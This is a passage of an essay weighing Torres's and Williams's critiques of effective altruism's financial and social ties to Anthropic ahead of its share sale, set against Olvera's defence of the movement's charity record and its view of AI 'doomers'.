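Torres (2026) had attacked the same ties on 18 September in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, which called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warned that selling its shares to the public would bring the movement billions of dollars. Much of the essay is about how effective altruists have used money before. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn a fortune in order to give it away. According to Torres, MacAskill had a budget of up to $10 million to promote a book,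 and his organisation bought a country house near Oxford for more than $18 million.

Torres and Williams both think that money and friendship have tied effective altruism to Anthropic. Williams objects that these ties prevent the movement from stopping dangerous AI. Torres calls the movement a cult and thinks it would be dangerous even without them. If every effective altruist sold their shares in Anthropic and campaigned for a ban on superintelligence, that would largely answer Williams's complaint about conflicts of interest, but not Torres's objection to the movement itself.

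One of Torres's points does bear on Williams's argument. MacAskill's advice on "earning to give" allowed people to work for firms he called immoral if their donations did enough good. Someone who joins an AI company they think might kill everyone, hoping to make it a little safer, reasons in much the same way. That reasoning can be right, but it is also very convenient for anyone who wants the salary, and the size of the coming share sale adds to the financial incentive.

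Effective altruists have a reasonable reply to much of this. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points out that charities the movement supports have saved about 340,000 lives by GiveWell's estimate, mostly young children's, through mosquito nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and vaccination. Olvera also thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement, and that many of its recruits care about AI but not about effective altruism. Most of the people she knows in it work on matters like computer chips, cyberattacks and how models break.

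Olvera also calls the "doomers" a loud minority, meaning people who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity above 50%, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does. MacAskill found that book's arguments disappointing. From many conversations, Olvera suspects that more of the doomers privately believe the chance is smaller and express certainty to get people to act. If she is right, they have given their opponents a good reason to distrust them. But this is her impression of what other people secretly think, and Yudkowsky, at least, has argued for years that doom is nearly certain, even though doing so has made him less popular.

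Olvera's defence is a good response to the White House memo, but it doesn't address Williams's objection. Williams doubts that a movement of moderate people who think the risk is real but manageable, and who have friends and savings at Anthropic, will ever tell the company to stop. The lives saved by mosquito nets don't resolve that doubt, because a donor can be right about malaria and still have a conflict of interest about AI.
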